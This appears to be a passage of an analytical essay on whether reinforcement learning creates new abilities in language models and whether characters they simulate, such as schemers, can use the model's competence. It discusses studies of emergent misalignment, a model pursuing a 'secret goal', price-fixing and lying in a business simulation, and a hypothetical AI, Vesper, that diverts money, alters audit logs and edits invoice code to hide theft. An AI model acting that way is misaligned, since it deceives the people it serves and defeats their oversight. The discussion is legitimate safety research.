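Tasks with several dependent steps are a more promising place to look for new ability. Zhai, Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model has to look up who the director is and then search for that name. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, it solved 77 before reinforcement and 81 after, gaining five and losing one. This is weak evidence of new ability, because a split at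 least that uneven would happen 22 per cent of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. On maths problems, which were not part of the training, the model gained three and lost three.

Their comparison with imitation is stronger. Another copy of the model learned to predict expert search steps for the same 200 training questions, and it solved 73 of the test questions. The reinforced model solved nine that this copy missed and missed one that it solved. In this experiment, the model learned more from being rewarded for success than from predicting an expert, though there were few examples and the researchers had constructed the "expert" steps from annotations.

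*KARL* (2026) describes a larger search agent that did better in two attempts after reinforcement than its base model did in 16. The paper takes this as a sign of new ability, but greater reliability could produce the same result. If reinforcement raised the chance of success per attempt from 5 to 40 per cent, the trained agent would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, compared with 56 per cent for the base model in 16.

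On long tasks, the difference between greater reliability and new ability becomes less clear. Suppose a task has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It completes the whole task about six times in a million attempts. If reinforcement raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it completes the task 35 per cent of the time. The model has learned no new step, but it now regularly completes a task that the base model almost never could. Zhai and colleagues explain their result in a similar way. They think reinforcement shifted the model towards strategies it already had, and that most of the improvement was in how it used the information it found.

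A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts any base model can solve any problem that has a written answer. The claim that a base model "already had" an ability is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement can help create ability, but attributes this to the whole system, in which search, interaction or new information changes what the model tries. The survey concludes that the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. That is probably as much as anyone can say in 2026, since most of the public evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

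### Byrnes on imitation

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes attributes nearly all of the competence of current language models to prediction. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that when such a model writes text that is part of a skilful plan, the explanation is "99%" that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances. Further training accounts for the remaining 1 per cent. He calls learning by prediction imitative learning. A person who predicts what somebody else will say still has to decide what to say herself, whereas a base model writes the word it predicts. Byrnes thinks that *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* misses this difference.

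He illustrates his figure with guesses at the probability that a model will produce a correct proof of something difficult. It is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after training on feedback from people or other models, and 30 per cent after reinforcement with verifiable rewards. In bits, pretraining contributes

log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156

and the later stages contribute about 8, so pretraining's share is 95 per cent. But a large part of those 156 bits presumably goes into writing readable mathematics of any kind. Anyone who actually needs the proof will care much more about the rise from 0.1 to 30 per cent.

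Byrnes also argues that reinforcement changes the network's weights much less than pretraining does, because most of its computing power goes into writing answers and relatively little into updating the weights. He warns that his rule of thumb may no longer hold if developers scale up reinforcement enough.

In his February 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), he still held that language models get their impressive abilities "almost entirely from imitative learning", citing Yue and colleagues as part of his evidence. The first commenter objected that reinforcement makes up a growing share of training, so older papers may not stay relevant for long. The objection is reasonable, because 450 training steps on a 7-billion-parameter model are limited evidence about a company's largest system.

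In the comments, Byrnes credits language models with deep as well as wide knowledge. He thinks they can imitate a student before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning itself in a way that would carry over to a completely new subject. In his view, models that rely on imitation will therefore never get far beyond what people have written. He agrees that prediction supplies competence, but doesn't share Sutskever's hope that it can produce someone much wiser than the people in the data.

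### Whether the argument still describes current models

If reinforcement mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, then prediction supplied those abilities, as the argument implies. But some of them were very unreliable before reinforcement. Qwen2.5-7B solved two thirds of its training problems within 256 attempts, but only a tenth on a single attempt. In maths, a program can pick out the attempt that worked. Someone trying to defraud a bank would be unlikely to succeed by sending it 256 messages of which only one was convincing. If competence means getting results, reinforcement supplied a large part of it even if it taught the model nothing new.

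The base model may have scored low partly because it wasn't always imitating a good mathematician. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave their base models no worked examples, and the answers were often badly formatted or made no sense. Reinforcement may have raised the score partly by making the model answer like a good mathematician every time.

If reinforcement created an ability, the requirement claim doesn't explain it, because the model didn't get it by predicting a skilled person's text. A character the model simulates might still be able to use that ability. A simulated schemer could then be as dangerous as the argument implies, but the danger would come from reinforcement rather than prediction.

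In 2024 a reviewer called the question of pure prediction academic, though still good practice for harder questions. The reviewer was right that it is academic for the no-ceiling claim. A program that checks proofs can reward a correct proof whether or not any human could have found it, so one no longer needs lists of prime factors to show that training can reward more than human ability. The requirement claim still matters as long as reinforcement can only build on what a model sometimes gets right, because what the model learned from prediction then determines where reinforcement can begin.

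The requirement claim has become harder to test. A chatbot's skill may come from reinforcement, and so may a new base model's, indirectly, because developers now train base models on text that other models have written. If a reinforced model wrote some of that text, a base model can learn by prediction a skill that the other model gained through reinforcement. Wen and colleagues already had a similar problem with Qwen2.5-32B. They didn't know what was in its training data, so they couldn't tell whether it had worked out the easier problems or remembered them. To find out what a model learns from predicting human text, someone would have to train a large model only on text from before chatbots existed and test it without any reinforcement.

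## Whether a simulated character can use the model's competence

If a network has become good at planning, whether from predicting text or from reinforcement, any conclusion about schemers also depends on the inheritance claim, which is that a character the network simulates can use that skill. This claim isn't obvious, even though the network writes every word the character says, because training on prediction also teaches a network when not to use its knowledge.

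### Playing below one's ability

A grandmaster who assumes that everyone will spot a trap predicts weak players' moves badly. Training a network to predict players' moves penalises the same mistake, so it discourages the network from playing too well in weak players' games as well as too badly in strong players' games. The chess network Allie, for example, adapts its play to the players' ratings.

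In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who plays you by guessing which errors you will make. His point is that a performer can be more capable than the character she plays. But the character doesn't gain her abilities. If she plays an accountant who can't recognise a forged invoice, the accountant pays it, even though the actress can tell it is forged.

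Something similar happens with computer code. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, build on the idea that a chatbot's assistant is itself a character. They note that base models can write good code but often don't, because good code isn't always the most probable continuation. A base model usually can't tell who wrote the text it is continuing, so its best prediction is an average over possible authors:

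p(x | c) = Σ p(a | c) p(x | a, c)

Suppose a file of code has a 70 per cent chance of coming from an average programmer, who leaves out a certain security check 60 per cent of the time, and a 30 per cent chance of coming from a careful one, who leaves it out 5 per cent of the time. A model that weights its predictions by how likely each author is will leave out the check 43.5 per cent of the time, even if it knows exactly how to write it.

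If the file already contains two precautions that careful programmers each take 95 per cent of the time and average ones half the time, the probability that the author is careful rises to 61 per cent, and the model leaves out the check only 27 per cent of the time. If the file instead contains a slip that average programmers make half the time and careful ones 5 per cent of the time, the chance that the model leaves out the check rises to 58 per cent. The model's own earlier output is also part of the text, so one careless step can make the next more likely.

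This makes a character's failures hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the correct temperature, and the mistake reveals a limit on the author's knowledge only in the second case. Likewise, if a simulated schemer produces a clumsy plan, the model may be incapable of a better one, or it may be accurately portraying a clumsy schemer.

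The claim that simulated characters inherit the model's abilities is false if taken literally, because a simulated chess beginner who used a grandmaster's skill would no longer be a beginner. A narrower, more plausible claim is that a character can use the model's abilities if the text presents the character as having them.

Even this may be too strong, since a character can be less capable than the person it imitates although the model has the relevant knowledge. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu and habryka discuss how people learn to avoid whatever throws them off. A model that imitates people has different weaknesses, which their habits don't protect it from. For example, a mathematician may do a long sum in her head because she knows she can. A model imitating her may skip the written steps too and get the sum wrong every time. dxu asked whether a model might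 therefore reach human-level intelligence internally before its output matched what people write. habryka strongly expected so, and predicted that such a model would also develop many abilities far beyond any person's. Reinforcement learning should reduce this problem, because the model then learns from feedback on its own answers instead of from how people avoid their mistakes.

### What characters share

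The main argument that a character inherits the model's competence is that one network produces every character. A network of limited size can't store a separate planning ability for each of the millions of people whose writing it predicts, but it can learn one general method and vary the goals, knowledge and manner for each character. Marks and colleagues describe simulating characters as a kind of "meta-agency" that further training can adapt to new goals and beliefs.

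They illustrate this with a story continued by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. He gives her a lukewarm reference that ruins her chances. To write this, the model has to keep track of what David wants, what Linda doesn't know and how an employer will read a lukewarm reference. It could use the same abilities for almost any other pair of rivals. The network doesn't need ambitions of its own to do this. As *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out, a model can show power-seeking behaviour because it is predicting agents who seek power.

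Characters probably also share much of the model's knowledge of the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls it implausible that large models simulate only one writer at a time, because what people write depends on their surroundings. It expects a model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in some detail and more distant things only roughly, since further detail reduces the loss less and less. If a model has learned how banks settle payments, an honest clerk and a fraudulent one can both use that knowledge. But the fraudulent clerk also has to plan around the settlement process, and knowing how it works doesn't guarantee that he can.

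The evidence from inside the networks is more about traits than skills. Marks and colleagues cite a 2024 study of features that are active when people in the training text are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When researchers injected these features into a chatbot's activity, the assistant behaved the same way. This is good evidence that the model represents the assistant partly with the same features it uses for other characters, but it doesn't show that the assistant and those characters use the same mechanisms to plan.

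Marks and colleagues also tested whether the assistant's preferences affect text in someone else's voice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to toss a coin. If it landed heads, the user would ask the model to solve a simple probability problem about dice, and if it landed tails, to help poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. So something the assistant learned in further training also influenced what the model wrote in the user's voice.

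A skill may not carry over to other characters as easily as a preference. Marks and colleagues find that further-trained models still mostly behave like base models outside the usual chat format. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without that format, it continued the text as if the request were a line in a programmer's notebook file. If reinforcement learning has made a model reliable mainly when it writes as the assistant, its other characters may be less reliable.

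In that case, the schemer with the best access to a chatbot's skills would be the assistant itself, if its goals changed. In a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, models trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues suggest that the training made the assistant more like the sort of person who would write such code. That person could be a malicious expert or a careless programmer, so such training could also make the assistant less skilled.

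### Roles and measured ability

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a role changes a model's results. Each request began with "If you were a", followed by a role such as "2-year-old" or "car mechanic". In one experiment, ChatGPT described 196 kinds of car without naming them, and an image-recognition system used the descriptions to identify photographs. The system was right about 4 per cent of the time with descriptions by a simulated 2-year-old and 54.9 per cent of the time with those by a simulated 20-year-old. The same network wrote both sets, so playing a 2-year-old must have kept ChatGPT from using most of what it knew about cars.

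The researchers then had Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, play a game in which it chose ten times between two options with uncertain rewards. Its average reward rose with the age of the role it was given up to 20, but did not change significantly between 20 and 60. Vicuna also answered multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It generally did best as an expert in the question's subject, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worse still as an expert in an unrelated one. These differences were less clear in subjects where its accuracy was close to chance, as one would expect if a role can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

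These results are better evidence that a role can lower a model's performance than that a character can use all of the model's abilities. The 20-year-old's descriptions might still have been much worse than ChatGPT's best. Some of the differences had nothing to do with expertise. For example, ChatGPT described both birds and cars better as a "white person" than as a "black person", which Salewski and colleagues attribute to bias in the model. A schemer's abilities may similarly depend on how the training text portrays schemers. But both models are now old, and none of the tasks required the long-term planning that a real scheme would.

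A character's state of mind may also affect how well it reasons. According to Marks and colleagues, Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed worse when it did. A difficult position in the game could have caused both. But if the panic did impair its reasoning, a model playing a desperate schemer might plan worse than the same model playing a calm one.

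### Asking for someone wiser

Sutskever suggested to Patel that a network could play someone wiser than anyone in its training data. This would require the network to extrapolate beyond the abilities it inherits from the people in that data. He argued that a network that predicts people well should also be able to guess how someone with a new set of characteristics would behave.

The claim that a model can simulate a person absent from its training text is convincing when that person's characteristics are new only in combination. If a model has learned tax law from some writers and Portuguese from others, it can probably play a tax lawyer who speaks Portuguese. The claim is less convincing for a person with more insight than anyone who has lived, because the model then has to go beyond every example it has seen. The chess networks that beat the players they learned from did so only by avoiding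 mistakes that most of those players also avoided. A prompt about a very wise person also resembles passages in novels and self-help books, whose authors were usually no wiser than other people.

Hubinger and colleagues tried something like this with a further-trained version of GPT-3.5. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it replied that the problem has no single solution. When they changed the title to present the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it wrote an introduction promising a full solution. They counted this as at least an apparent attempt, but said they couldn't tell whether it was the model's best. The introduction mostly listed what the report would discuss, so the new title may have changed the style more than the substance.

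They also point out that a model may have an ability that no prompt of this kind can elicit. If a model predicts only what somebody could write today, and nobody alive could plausibly solve a certain problem, it will predict a failed attempt even if it could solve the problem itself.

If the prompt makes it clear that the solution is real, the most likely author may be an AI. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the players would most likely have been outstanding people, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a machine. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a document's author is an extremely capable AI. Suppose also that such an AI would solve the problem half the time, and a human once in 10 million attempts. If the document contains a solution, the odds are about 500 to 1 that an AI wrote it.

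Hubinger and colleagues worry about what the imagined AI would want. Some such AIs would publish a false solution to manipulate their readers, and a model that predicts one of them may produce something manipulative. This can be dangerous even if the model isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who tries hard to write what a hostile superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should trust. Playing the part makes neither the researcher nor the model more intelligent, so asking a model for text beyond its ability can make its character more hostile without making it more capable.

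Their January 2023 paper recommends asking for no more than the model can do. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, which makes it easier to draw out abilities that a model would otherwise not show, at least on tasks where a program can check the answer.

### The objection from fiction

Some of the best-known scheming machines are characters in novels and films. To predict what such a machine will do next, a model needs to know what a writer would make it do, and the writer doesn't need to know how to take over a power station. The author decides whether a plan succeeds, however clever it is. If the author wants it to succeed, the guard falls asleep and the password turns out to be his daughter's birthday. A model could therefore predict such stories very well without learning anything about which schemes work.

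Marks and colleagues report a result that fits this objection. They had Claude Opus 4 continue private reasoning that began "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model completed the sentence with making paperclips, the standard example in stories and essays about dangerous AI. They think it extremely implausible that the assistant's training encouraged this goal, and suggest that it came from familiar AI characters. The reasoning included a remark that nobody could detect the goal unless the assistant mentioned it, but no plan for making paperclips, and the assistant then gave the user a harmless answer.

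The reply to the objection is that a fictional character can take part in real events. *Large language models as actors* (2025) quotes Colin Fraser on playing noughts and crosses with Claude. In his view the opponent is fictional, but the game exists both in the story the model is writing and in the real world. If the character puts a nought in the last open square of a row, it blocks that line in the real game too. In the same way, a command that a simulated character runs on a real computer has real effects.

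A short story about Vesper, an AI that handles a company's invoices and secretly diverts small sums to itself, might include the sentence "That night, Vesper altered the audit log." A model that continues the story needs to match its pace and tone, and should keep track of earlier details, such as an accountant who works late. It doesn't need to know how audit logs work, because the story can continue with "Nobody noticed." If the author gets the technical details wrong, as novelists often do, a model that always corrected them would predict the story less accurately.

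Suppose a model is playing Vesper in a coding task, with access to the company's real software. Vesper changes the program that adds up the invoices, and the company's automatic checks report that the total is $6.75 too low. The model can still write that nobody noticed, but this won't change the report. To keep playing Vesper as capable, the model has to work out which part of the program caused the error and what else depends on the total. If it changes the wrong line, the next report will show another error.

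The model could have learned these skills from manuals, bug reports and programmers' discussions of their mistakes rather than from stories about schemers, and reinforcement may have made the skills more reliable. An honest programmer who found the same difference would do much of the same work. The model can therefore simulate a schemer whose goal comes from a novel, using skills it learned mostly from people fixing their software.

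This is the best case for inheritance, but a real environment doesn't force a character to be competent. The model may still write like a novelist and have Vesper announce, without checking, that the accounts balance. If several of Vesper's commands fail, the text starts to look like the work of someone incompetent, and a model that is still predicting the author may continue it with more mistakes. Reinforcement on programming tasks counteracts this by rewarding a model for recovering from its errors.

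Marks and colleagues describe a 2026 simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximise profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. This shows that a model can pursue a goal dishonestly in an environment that responds to its actions, but it does not show that a simulated character chose those actions.

Vesper also has to keep the theft secret, which is harder to learn than the programming. It has to judge which sums nobody will question and what an auditor will ask. Court cases and audit manuals help with this, but they mostly describe people who were caught. Feedback is also much slower, because a program can report a wrong total within a second, while a suspicious auditor may wait weeks before telling anyone. Vesper is therefore more likely to be good at changing the software than at hiding the theft.
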